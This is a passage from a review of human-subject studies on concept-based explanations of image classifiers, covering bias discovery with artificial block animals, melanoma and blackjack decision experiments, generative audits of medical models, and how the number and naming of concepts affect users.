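| CRAFT, concepts only | 85% | 85% | 53% |
| CRAFT with concept heat maps | 94% | 86% | 52% |
| Best ordinary heat map | 82% | 85% | 60% |

Fel and colleagues report these results as utility scores, which are participants' accuracy with a method divided by accuracy without explanations. For huskies and wolves, CRAFT scores 94.5 / 61.6 = 1.53 and ACE scores 1.15.

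CRAFT's result for huskies and wolves is the best evidence that discovered concepts can teach people how a classifier works. After five examples with explanations, participants correctly predicted 91% of the classifier's outputs on new images. The heat maps contributed to this, but CRAFT's concepts scored 14 points higher than ACE's even without them. A poor result for one discovery method is therefore weak evidence about discovered concepts in general.

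For the leaves, people shown CRAFT's explanations scored 11 points higher than people shown none, but only one point higher than people shown the best ordinary heat map. That one-point difference is too small to matter with groups of this size. For the foxes, all three groups shown concepts did worse than people shown no explanations. With the full version of CRAFT, accuracy fell from 57% in the first round to 49% in the third, so more examples did not help. Fel and colleagues note that no method has yet beaten the no-explanation baseline on the foxes.

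#### Splitting a concept into sub-concepts

Fel and colleagues also ran two recognition experiments to check whether concepts become clearer when CRAFT splits them into sub-concepts. The participants were 36 people who worked in machine learning and 37 who did not. In the first experiment, they saw five crops and looked for the one that showed a different concept from the same class. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The specialists found the intruder 70% of the time with the original concepts and 75% with the sub-concepts, and the lay participants 61% and 67%. Only the lay participants' improvement was significant.

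In the second experiment, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a sub-concept and its parent, and chose which of the two groups of images it fitted better. Both specialists and lay participants chose the sub-concept about three times out of four. Splitting concepts seems to make them more coherent, but neither experiment tested whether this helps people predict what the classifier will do.

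### Finding planted biases

Bias discovery requires people to say why the model gives its answer, which forward prediction does not. Their explanations are hard to score on ordinary photographs because researchers rarely know for certain what a classifier relies on. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) describes software that creates artificial pictures for bias discovery experiments. Each picture shows one of two abstract animals made of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. Researchers control the animal's leg position, colour, block shape and posture, as well as the background colour, and can link any of these to the class.

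Artificial block animals also keep prior knowledge out of the experiment, because no participant is an expert on them beforehand. Schuessler and colleagues mention an earlier study with photographs in which some participants reasoned about particular pieces of horse-riding equipment that others would not have known.

Sixt and colleagues used the software to compare explanations. Their two animals, Peeky and Stretchy, differ in whether one pair of legs is shifted inwards or outwards. On a scale from 0 to 1, Peekies have a leg position of up to 0.52 and Stretchies of at least 0.48. Leg positions between 0.48 and 0.52 give no information about the class, which encourages the classifier to use other features.

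Sixt and colleagues planted two biases, one in colour and one in block shape. In the ambiguous range, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue, so colour helped identify the class when the legs did not. Outside that range, the link with colour gradually disappeared. Clear Peekies had mostly cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly round ones, but in the ambiguous range shape was random. Shape therefore correlated with the class but added no information to what the legs showed. Background and posture had no link to the class.

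A classifier does not necessarily learn a planted bias, so the researchers measured what it had learned by changing one attribute of an image at a time and recording how the output changed.

| Attribute | Predictions that changed | Median change in score | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |
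| Posture: rotation | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| Posture: bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |

R² is the share of the variation in the score's response that a straight-line fit to the attribute changes explains. It is high for an attribute that pushes the output consistently in one direction. By this measure, leg position, colour and shape were relevant, and background and posture were not. The other two columns are less clear. Rotating the animal changed the score slightly more than changing the shape of its blocks did, but not in a consistent direction. Someone who called posture relevant therefore had some justification, although Sixt and colleagues counted the answer as wrong.

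#### Three ways to explain the classifier

Each participant saw 50 images in one of three arrangements. The baseline was a grid sorted by the classifier's output, with columns running from "very certain" for one animal, through "unsure", to "very certain" for the other. It contained no explanation beyond the outputs.

The second arrangement used counterfactuals, which are images altered to change the classifier's output. The classifier was an invertible network, which turns an image into a list of numbers, z, and can turn any such list back into an image. Its score is w · z + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Adding αw to z raises the score by α(w · w). For example, if w = (1, 2), then w · w = 5, so α = 0.2 raises the score by 1. Converting the new list back gives an image with the new score. Each row showed one animal changing step by step in this way.

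The third arrangement showed five discovered concepts, each as rows of example images with highlighted regions. Sixt and colleagues adapted ICE to extract ten concepts and kept the five that correlated most with the output.

Participants were fluent in English, had a degree, and earned a bonus for each correct answer. They watched three tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. Of the 240 who finished, the researchers excluded 48 whose written answers suggested copying or a serious misunderstanding. This left 71 people with the grid, 62 with counterfactuals and 59 with concepts. The table shows how often they correctly judged each attribute relevant or irrelevant.

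| Attribute | Correct answer | Grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Participants did far worse with discovered concepts than with the plain grid, a highly significant difference. Overall, their performance did not differ significantly between counterfactuals and the grid. Counterfactuals helped people notice the legs and the colour bias, but they also changed the background very slightly, and some participants took this as a sign that the background mattered.

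Colour was the hardest bias to find with the grid. In a preliminary study by Sixt and colleagues, 49% of 43 participants found it, and in a similar test by Schuessler and colleagues, 43% of 30 did. This left room for a better explanation to help.

#### Why the concepts failed

Among people who saw concepts, about 81% said that the background mattered, but only 46% said so of the legs, the one feature that defines the two animals, so they were not simply guessing or calling everything irrelevant. Their written answers suggest why they responded this way. They expected the highlighting to pick out a relevant feature completely and consistently, but one participant complained that every image had "minimally the entire animal highlighted". Colour, block shape and leg position all appear in the same pixels, so highlighting the animal could indicate any of them. For this reason, Sixt and colleagues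 had predicted before the study that concepts would do worse than the grid.

The concepts themselves may also have been poor. Their correlations with the classifier's output were between 0.21 and 0.34, so each concept alone accounted for only 4% to 12% of the variation. Even a participant who interpreted a concept correctly would have learned little about the classifier. Because the correlations were so weak, each concept would have included images of both Peeky and Stretchy, so the researchers did not label the concepts as signs of either animal. The grid, however, directly showed which images the classifier had assigned to each animal.

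Another problem is that Sixt and colleagues used a modified version of Zhang and colleagues' ICE. The invertible network's activations include negative numbers, so Sixt and colleagues used a factorisation that allows them. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, people had found concepts from such a factorisation much harder to match, so the modified version may have lost the property that makes ICE's concepts readable.

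The study had no condition with hand-labelled concepts. If participants had seen a list of TCAV scores for "red animal", "round blocks" and "legs outwards", they could have read most of the answers off it. This would have favoured hand-labelled concepts unfairly, because whoever wrote the list would have known which attributes the questions covered. A fairer test would have people write the list before they learn what the researchers planted.

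### An experiment with captions

The TCAV paper also tested whether people could tell what a network relied on. The researchers printed words at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one training set, the caption always matched the picture, and in the others a random word replaced some or all of the captions. They trained a network on each set, then tested it on photographs without captions, where a network that had relied on the words would do badly.

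Fifty people on Mechanical Turk each saw heat maps for one of two networks, one trained with captions that always matched the picture and the other with random captions. For each class, they looked at four images with heat maps and rated from 1 to 10 how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They gave the higher rating to the one that mattered more 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those who were wrong were about as likely to be very confident as those who were right.

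TCAV's scores for the pictures and captions closely matched what the networks relied on. The developers showed this by comparing the scores with the networks' accuracy on photographs without captions. They describe no participants who saw TCAV scores, so the human experiment is evidence against heat maps but not evidence for concepts.

In their review, Yeh and colleagues nevertheless write that people were "almost always" right when they had TCAV scores. They give no figure and cite only the original work, which contains no such result. One of them also led the development of TCAV, so the statement may refer to an unpublished test. Even if it is correct, the task would have been very easy. Someone who sees a score of 0.9 for the picture and 0.2 for the caption can say which mattered more without interpreting anything.

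### What separates good scores from poor ones

Guessing would score 50% in all the prediction and bias tasks. People scored between 65% and 82% with hand-labelled concepts, and between 32% and 94% with discovered concepts. Both the best and the worst results come from discovered concepts, so the origin of the concepts cannot be the main reason for the differences.

One likely reason is that only some properties occupy their own region of the image. A crop or heat map can isolate the background that distinguishes huskies from wolves, but highlighting cannot separate a block animal's colour from its shape. Words can, because "red" and "round" mean different things even when they describe the same pixels. This is a good reason to expect hand-labelled concepts to do better when properties overlap, but none of these experiments tested it. Automatically generated words should have the same advantage,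 since it would come from using words and not from human labelling.

The timing of the explanation also affects the scores. Unlike CRAFT's participants, those in the bird and zebra studies had an explanation for the image whose output they were predicting. This makes CRAFT's 94% more impressive than the zebra study's 82%, although the classifier's reliance on the background may have made the rule for huskies and wolves easy to learn.

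### Concepts that people would not have guessed

Words can help only if the right ones are on the list, and TCAV's users have to guess which concepts to test. *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning* (Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) presents RLPO, a method meant to remove this guesswork by using an image generator to draw the concepts. A model that answers questions about pictures first supplies 20 keywords for a class, such as "stripes" or "mud" for zebras. An algorithm picks a keyword, the generator draws two groups of images from it, and TCAV scores both groups. RLPO adjusts the generator to draw more images like the higher-scoring group and repeats the process until the score passes a threshold, usually 0.7. The concepts start as generated words, but the classifier's activations shape the pictures that people see.

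Taparia and colleagues showed 50 people ten images each. Each image came with two concepts, one from RLPO and one from a method that takes its concepts from the class's own photographs, such as CRAFT. Participants chose the concept the classifier could have used, or chose both or neither. The table shows how often they chose each concept.

| Participants | Concepts from the class's photographs | RLPO's concepts |
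|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 93% | 8% |
| Computer science graduates | 90% | 35% |

Taparia and colleagues count the low figures in RLPO's favour, because they indicate that the method finds concepts people would not think of. This is reasonable if the classifier uses those concepts, since an explanation that confirms what people already believe is of little use to someone looking for a hidden bias. But people would also reject a concept that had nothing to do with the classifier, so their answers don't show whether the classifier uses the concepts they reject.

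The argument therefore depends on TCAV. Both kinds of concept had similar TCAV scores, but RLPO trains its generator to produce images that TCAV scores highly, so a high score is weaker evidence for its concepts than for concepts found in other ways. Schrouff and colleagues also found that TCAV can give significant scores to irrelevant concepts. In one test, a network judged whether a bar was vertical or horizontal, and the bar's colour made no difference to its answers. TCAV still gave colour significant scores in two of the network's three layers.

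In a second study, 19 machine-learning engineers saw RLPO's concepts for "zebra" and chose the ones they thought relevant. All chose "stripes" and some chose "mud", but most missed "running", a set of images of trees. They then saw where each concept appeared in a photograph. Eighteen agreed that the explanation helped them understand the network better, and 16 agreed that it gave them new insights.

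The engineers' difficulty with "running" supports the case against relying on a list of concepts that people write in advance. Few people would think to test trees as a concept for zebras, and the keyword attached to these images would not have led them to it. The engineers' approval is weaker evidence, because the study had no comparison group and nobody asked the engineers to predict an output or name a bias after seeing the explanation.

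## Studies of clinicians and others who make decisions with a model

Several teams have used hand-labelled concepts in studies that measure how many cases people get right with a model's help. Specialists have also examined attributes that an algorithm extracted from medical classifiers, but to learn what the classifiers relied on rather than to make diagnoses.

### Skin images and blackjack

Furby and colleagues ran two experiments with concept bottleneck models. In one, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged ten skin images as malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model gave its diagnosis and its scores for 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", from a vocabulary that two dermatologists had chosen.

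The clinicians got 78% right, compared with 70% for the model on the same images. But the experiment can't show whether the concepts helped, because all the clinicians saw them and none worked alone or with only the model's diagnosis. One of the two groups also saw heat maps and scored 82%, against 75% for the other, but the difference was not statistically significant with so few people. Furby and colleagues caution that the sample was small and that the clinicians had only one image of each case and no patient history.

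The blackjack experiment did include people who saw no concepts. Its 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games, the first without the model. The classifier took a picture of the cards and suggested a move. Its concepts were facts about the game, such as the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. Furby and colleagues compared each move with a published strategy guide, so a lucky win did not raise anyone's score. They used an accurate model and one made less accurate by training it on cards with differently drawn aces and sevens. Participants were in eight groups of about 13, and the table covers the six that saw no heat maps.

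| What participants had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Could correct concepts but never did | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Corrected at least one concept | 83.8% | 84.3% |

In the first game, without the model, people chose the right move 74% of the time. Seeing concepts as well as the suggested move added 6.4 percentage points with the accurate model and 3.3 with the inaccurate one. Together these gains were barely significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.042), which looks for a change in one direction only. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.08. The abstract reports no significant increase in accuracy, but the paper's tests support this only for corrections.

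Blackjack is also an easy case for concepts because a player can check each one, such as whether a hand totals 16, by adding up the cards. Dermatologists, however, can disagree about whether a lesion is a plaque.

The gain did not show up in the participants' own ratings. People who saw only the accurate model's moves gave an overall score of 0.74 out of 1 on a questionnaire about explanation quality, the same as several groups that were shown concepts.

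### Corrections made by people

Koh and colleagues' simulated corrections reduced the models' errors, but real users made fewer corrections and benefited less. Of the 52 blackjack players who could correct concepts, 23 did so. They were more accurate than the others with the inaccurate model and slightly less accurate with the accurate one, but the overall difference was not significant. Players chose whether to make corrections, so those who did may have been more careful.

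In the skin experiment, seven of the 12 clinicians made 93 changes to concept values, of which 14 altered the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues counted a change as an error correction if the clinician changed that concept only once for the image and moved its value close to 0 or 1. By that rule, 48 changes were corrections, and the other 45 were mostly attempts to see how the model would react.

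The clinicians' changes maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept scores but generally did not improve the model's diagnoses. Only the inaccurate blackjack model gave better answers after people made changes. Furby and colleagues conclude that people and models weigh the concepts differently. A dermatologist may correct the sign they consider decisive without changing the model's diagnosis, because the model gives that sign little weight.

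Bogani and colleagues found that people who classified emails mainly changed concepts that the model had got wrong, as intended, but participants who could make changes scored 83%, no more than those who could only look at the concepts. Their second study used photographs of two sparrow species and six CUB attributes. Across both studies, the team reports benefits only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts and actively used the controls. The last condition again depends on who chooses to use the controls.

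### Melanoma diagnosis on a larger scale

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested expert-defined attributes on 116 clinicians. Fourteen dermatologists had first labelled and outlined established signs of melanoma and of harmless moles (nevi) in 3,611 images. The model learned to detect these signs, and it diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma signs.

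The clinicians diagnosed images first alone, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis plus an explanation, which gave the signs in words, outlines of the relevant regions and the model's confidence. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on nevi, was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation. The gain from the diagnosis was highly significant, but the further gain of 0.9 points from the explanation was not significant (p = 0.34). With the explanation, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same.

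Chanda and colleagues report significant average increases of 12% in clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses and 18% in their trust in the model. These percentages make the changes look larger than they were. Judging by the paper's average scores, confidence rose from about 7.5 to 7.8 and trust from about 6.7 to 7.0, on a scale from 1 to 10. The discrepancy probably comes from averaging the percentage changes for each image, because a rise from 2 to 4 counts as +100% and a fall from 4 to 2 as only −50%.

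When clinicians and the model both diagnosed melanoma, the clinicians tended to trust the model more if it listed the same signs they had chosen earlier. This did not hold for nevi. The model's most common explanation for a nevus was "melanoma simulator", a term from a vocabulary written by experts. One annotator had given this label to most of the nevi, and many participants rejected it.

A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a better result. It tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists who each diagnosed 16 images, first with only the model's diagnosis and then with an explanation as well. Adding the explanation raised balanced accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.013), but it amounts to less than half an additional correct diagnosis per dermatologist.

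The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference from 2024. The new model was more accurate, participants did not have to rate their trust and confidence as they worked, and the explanation contained only the sign the model was most certain of. But some of the gain could come from practice, because everyone saw the explanations on their second pass through the same images and no group made a second pass without them. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember few medical images, which makes it less likely that participants recalled their earlier answers but doesn't exclude a general benefit from practice. They also say that studies in real clinics are needed to establish the benefit conclusively. All the lesions in their study had been suspicious enough for a biopsy, whereas most lesions in a clinic are clearly benign.

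The two studies also had different results on who benefits from explanations. In the 2024 study, clinicians who were most involved in dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a magnifying device, benefited slightly more. The 2025 study found no link between experience and benefit, but it measured experience in years of practice instead of involvement in dermoscopy.

Heat maps, like concepts, have shown only a small gain over the diagnosis alone. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the model's prediction and to 88.5% when they also had heat maps, but the second increase was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

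In *Concept-Driven Explainability Methods for AI in Medical Diagnostics*, Šimko (2025) asked a pathologist to rate twelve kinds of explanation in a prototype for grading breast cancer. She gave 8 out of 10 to the two kinds based on concepts that an expert proposes, and 1 out of 10 to eight of the others. These ratings are one person's opinion, and she made no diagnoses with the prototype, so they don't show whether the explanations would improve clinicians' decisions.

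### Over-trust

Trusting a model more improves people's decisions only when the model's answers are right. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation of wrong advice makes people trust the advice more than they should.

Furby and colleagues measured how often clinicians agreed with the model. On images where the clinicians changed no concepts, they agreed with its diagnosis 82% of the time. The model was right on 70% of the images, so a clinician who never made a mistake would have agreed with it about 70% of the time. The extra agreement means that clinicians accepted some wrong diagnoses. Across all the images, their accuracy and agreement imply that they accepted roughly half of the model's errors. When clinicians changed concepts, they agreed with the original diagnosis only 66% of the time. Changing concepts may have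 made them more critical, or they may have changed concepts because they already doubted the diagnosis.

In blackjack, concepts raised players' agreement with the accurate model from 80% to 85% and with the inaccurate one from 70% to 74%. Agreement was even higher on moves where players had changed a concept, but their accuracy improved only with the inaccurate model. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign of over-trust. That is an odd description of people using a model that was right 99% of the time in tests, but correcting concepts does create a risk. A player who miscounts a hand and "corrects" the total can make a good model suggest a bad move, and may then take that suggestion as confirmation.

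The 2024 melanoma study made a more direct comparison. When the model was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63% of the time if they saw only its diagnosis and 68% of the time if they also saw the explanation. The increase was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with a range from a drop of 1 percentage point to a rise of 11.

Bogani and colleagues found the opposite with emails. When the model was wrong, participants who saw only its prediction were right 55% of the time, and those who also saw the concepts were right 68% (p = 0.047). Each person saw only two such emails, so the effect size is uncertain. The concepts probably helped because anyone can reread an email and check whether it asks for a reply. If the model missed the request, the reader has reason to doubt its prediction. Checking a skin lesion for signs of melanoma takes much the same skill as diagnosing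 it, so a doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis may also be unsure of the concepts.

### What specialists saw in extracted attributes

Work on automatically extracted concepts in medicine has used specialists in a different role. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) studied classifiers for eight tasks, using photographs of the eye, images of the retina and chest X-rays. Their method, StylEx, trains an image generator to redraw the pictures without changing the classifier's output. The generator represents each picture as a list of numbers, many of which each control one visible property. An algorithm raises and lowers every number in turn, redraws the picture and records how the classifier's output changes. It keeps the numbers that most often change the output substantially. The attributes these numbers control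 count as discovered concepts because finding them requires no concept labels, although the algorithm finds them in the generator and not in the classifier's activations.

A panel of medical specialists, engineers and social scientists then looked at pictures with one attribute increased or decreased. The table gives some of their interpretations.

| Classifier's task | What changed in the picture | The panel's interpretation |
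|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes extending into the lens | Known sign |
| Smoking, from the retina | Wider veins | Known association |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Larger left side of the heart | Known sign |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Exposure of the X-ray | Possibly due to the portable machines used for sicker patients |
| Low haemoglobin, from the outer eye | Thicker eyeliner | Probably reflects sex, since low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age |
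| Poorly controlled blood sugar, from the outer eye | Paler eyelid margin | Possibly a subtle sign of gland disease |

A specialist would be unlikely to list eyeliner as a concept in advance. The pale eyelid margin might be new medical knowledge, though Lang and colleagues stress that their method finds correlations and that the idea needs testing. For some attributes, the experts could see that the picture changed but could not describe or explain the change. Lang and colleagues intend the method for studying models and datasets, not for clinical practice, and they did not measure diagnoses made with its help.

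DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from similar-looking lesions, including two from smartphone apps. For each image, a generator produced one version that the classifier would label benign and another that it would label malignant. Two dermatologists independently compared thousands of these pairs without knowing which version was which, and described every difference they noticed in their own words. The generator therefore found the changes that affected the classifier's output, while the dermatologists separated those changes into concepts and named them.

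The dermatologists recognised much of what they saw. Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and dermatologists also associate it with melanoma. Some classifiers responded to irregular pigment networks or to a blue-white veil over the lesion, both established signs of melanoma.

Other differences lay outside the lesion. Hair on the surrounding skin usually made the classifiers' predictions for magnified images more benign. A pinker background affected most classifiers' predictions, but not always in the same direction. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colours of 20,260 images by computer. As the dermatologists' observations had suggested, pinker images led to more benign predictions from the classifier DeepDerm and more malignant ones from Scanoma, one of the apps. A change of lighting could therefore affect the result. Darker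 surrounding skin was also associated with malignant predictions, which could disadvantage patients with dark skin, although skin tone could not be separated from lighting in the images.

The dermatologists said which picture in each pair looked more like a melanoma, but only so that the researchers could compare their judgement with the classifier's. They did not use the classifier to help diagnose patients, either before or after learning what it relied on. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that experts may overlook patterns that have no counterpart in human thinking.

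### Two different questions

The melanoma and blackjack experiments tested whether people make better decisions about a single case when the model lists familiar concepts. The audits examined what a model relies on across many cases and did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. An attribute that is valuable in an audit can be of little use in a consultation. A developer who learns about the eyeliner can collect better data or retrain the classifier. A doctor with one patient would need to know how much the eyeliner had affected that patient's result, and neither audit tested whether doctors could use such information.

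Hand-labelled concepts have the opposite limitation. The 2024 melanoma model can explain its diagnoses only by signs on the dermatologists' list, so its explanations could never show that it had responded to a pink background. Chanda and colleagues say that they gave up the chance to find patterns humans do not observe. They reduced the risk of shortcuts by training the model to attend to the regions that dermatologists had outlined. In its heat maps, the average weight inside the lesion was 36 times the weight outside, compared with 4 times for an ordinary network. The human labels therefore changed the classifier as well as the explanation, and a comparison with discovered concepts would have to separate the two effects.

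None of these studies gave decision-makers both kinds of concept, and none measured whether discovered concepts improve a clinician's decisions. A dermatologist might diagnose more accurately after reading a hand-labelled concept such as "irregular pigment network", or after a warning that the app tends to classify pinkish photographs as melanoma, but only the first kind of help has been tested.

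## Effects of how many concepts are shown and how they are named

Studies usually show people hand-labelled concepts as words and discovered concepts as unnamed image patches. A study that compares them this way cannot separate the effect of a concept's origin from the effect of its presentation.

The problem is worst in indirect comparisons. Participants who predicted a bird classifier's output from CUB attributes read up to seven named terms, while those who judged the block animals saw five unnamed concepts, each shown as rows of highlighted images. The two head-to-head recognition tests avoided this difference by showing both kinds of concept as images, but this removed the words that people usually see with hand-labelled concepts.

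### Adding words to pictures

Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, showed 24 participants mock-up explanations of a bird classifier as heat maps, prototypes and named concepts. Each type had a static version and three interactive ones. In one interactive version, hovering over a heat map or prototype showed the name of the nearest bird part, and hovering over a named concept marked its position in the photograph.

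Participants significantly preferred this version to the static one and found it easier to connect the pixels with their meaning. Pictures and words worked better together, although the concepts came from the same source in both versions. However, participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between versions. The mock-ups also presumably had correct part names, which real naming methods cannot guarantee.

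Without words, people may also be unsure how general a concept is. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested this with 33 people and a simulated railway-safety AI like the one in Müller and Klausing's study. If a photograph showed someone walking on the tracks, the AI's snippets from other images might show people doing various things there. Such snippets would suggest that the AI had learned what matters for danger, and Müller expected participants to rate an AI that used them as highly as one whose snippets matched the photograph exactly. Participants rated it lower, about the same as an AI whose snippets all showed the same wrong action. The AI's concepts had no names, and a name such as "person on the tracks" might have made the generalisation obvious.

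### How many concepts people can use

A named concept helps only if people can find it in the picture, and this gets harder as more concepts are shown. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested 125 people on Mechanical Turk with explanations of a scene classifier. The concepts, such as "wall", "sky" and "streetlight", were all hand-labelled.

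The explanation for a scene starts from a constant and adds or subtracts a weight for each concept in the photograph. In the example from the instructions, "golf course" starts at 3.71, grass adds 2.61 and sky adds 1.85. A photograph with grass, sky and none of the other listed concepts scores 8.17 for "golf course". Someone who overlooks the sky gets 6.32, and a different scene may then have the highest score.

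Participants ticked the concepts they saw in each image, and the interface calculated the scores for four scenes, identified only by letters. They then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Three groups had explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth saw ten example photographs for each scene instead. The group with 32 concepts had 50 people, who judged five images each because ten took too long. The other groups had 25 people each, who all judged ten images.

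The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model's output predicted | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% (27.7) | 64.8% (23.9) | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% (28.5) | 63.2% (26.9) | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% (24.9) | 63.6% (22.2) | 46.2 seconds |
| Example photographs | – | 60.0% (30.2) | 11.6 seconds |

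The recognition score is the share of concepts present in the image that participants ticked, ignoring wrong ticks. Even with eight concepts listed, participants missed more than a quarter of those present. Scores fell as the lists got longer, which may be partly because longer lists include less familiar terms, such as "trade name", "ashcan" and "pedestal" in one list of 32.

Prediction accuracy hardly changed, probably because many of the extra concepts had little weight. In one sample explanation with 32 concepts, the weights ranged in size from 2.73 for "skyscraper" to 0.07 for "mountain", so overlooking a mountain would rarely change the answer.

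The table's results for concepts and example photographs are not straightforward to compare. For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues counted the scene that scored highest based on the concepts participants ticked, not the scene participants chose. The group with example photographs ticked nothing, so its 60.0% must reflect people's own choices. The selection of images also favoured the concepts, because it included only images for which the explanation gave the model's actual output when all the concepts were ticked correctly. Perfect recognition would therefore have guaranteed 100%.

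#### The wide spread of scores

If the standard deviations describe differences between participants, the average for a group of 25 is uncertain by about 5 or 6 points in either direction. Eight concepts scored 4.8 points higher than example photographs, but the true difference could then be anywhere from 10 points in favour of the photographs to 20 points in favour of the concepts. The 15-point drop in recognition between 8 and 32 concepts is more certain, but the true drop could be anywhere from 2 to 28 points.

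Some of the spread is luck. If everyone had a 64% chance of being right on each image, the standard deviation of their scores would be about 15 points over ten images and about 21 points over five. Luck could therefore account for nearly all of the spread with 32 concepts, where participants judged only five images, but not for the 30-point spread with example photographs. Either some people were much better at the task than others, or some sets of images were much easier. An average of 60% or 65% is therefore a poor predictor of how well a particular user would do.

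#### Where the limit of 32 comes from

Participants also chose how many concepts they would want, after seeing a chart of how often explanations of each length matched the model's output. 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64, which leaves 12% for the only other option, 4 concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should have no more than 32 concepts.

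This limit reflects people's preferences rather than their performance on the recognition task, which nobody did with more than 32 concepts. Recognition was already lower with 16 concepts than with 8. The preferences also depend on the chart, and more people would probably have chosen eight concepts if eight had matched the model almost as often as 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that developers looking for faults might accept longer lists than these participants, who knew little about machine learning.

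The number of concepts is a second confound in comparisons between hand-labelled and discovered concepts. CUB and Broden offer hundreds of hand-labelled concepts, whereas studies of discovered concepts often show about five. Someone who saw every hand-labelled concept would have the help of names but would face a long list. Showing only the most important concepts shortens the list, but the explanation then matches the model less often. Another option is a slider that hides less important parts of an explanation, which half of Panigrahi and colleagues' participants said made it less overwhelming.

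### People naming what a network highlights

People can name automatically discovered concepts. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018), five people named what a bird classifier responded to in photographs of 12 CUB species. The researchers first compressed the 4,096 activations of one layer into five features per species, with almost no effect on accuracy. For each photograph, they took the fewest features that made up 90% of the evidence for the species and produced a heat map for each feature. This gave 1,502 heat maps for 691 photographs.

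The annotators saw all the heat maps for a species without knowing which feature each came from. They sorted the maps into groups, named the groups, and left out any maps they could not interpret.

Naming the concepts made it possible to count how often the classifier relied on particular features across many photographs. According to one annotator's names, it relied on the eye alone for 88% of the black-capped vireos, and on the eye and closed wing for 57% of the Laysan albatrosses. A developer could use these counts to question whether an eye is enough to identify a bird. But the black-capped vireo has white markings around its eyes, and a classifier that relied on those markings could produce the same heat maps, in which case the name "eye" would mislead the developer about which feature it used.

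For most species, annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the heat maps unnamed. Some of these highlighted the edge of the image or an unclear part of the background, which Hamidi-Haines and colleagues regard as a possible warning about the classifier. Others made sense but had too few similar heat maps to form a group. The method reports unnamed heat maps as "other", so the user can see that the explanation is incomplete.

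The annotators agreed more on how to group the heat maps than on what to name the groups. When the researchers paired two annotators' groups one to one, the pairs covered 78% of the heat maps that both annotators had named. Within these pairs, the names meant the same thing only 57% of the time. This rose to 98% when a broader or narrower name also counted as a match, such as "wing" for "open wing". Hamidi-Haines and colleagues conclude that the exact words "should not be trusted". A user who reads "wing" may therefore be looking at what another annotator would have called "open wing", and would expect the wrong thing from a bird with folded wings.

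The groups also did not correspond closely to the network's features. Only a little over half of the named heat maps from a feature belonged to that feature's most common group. Many automatic methods give each concept exactly one name, but a single name for each of these features would have failed to fit nearly half of its named heat maps.

#### Crowd workers and a searchable table

*What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021) describes SECA, a method for analysing the concepts people name in heat maps. People draw boxes around what they recognise in the highlighted areas and write down the object and its properties, such as "cross" and "orange". Software merges similar words and builds a table of which concepts occur in which images. Statistical tests then measure how strongly each concept is associated with each predicted class, on a scale from 0 to 1.

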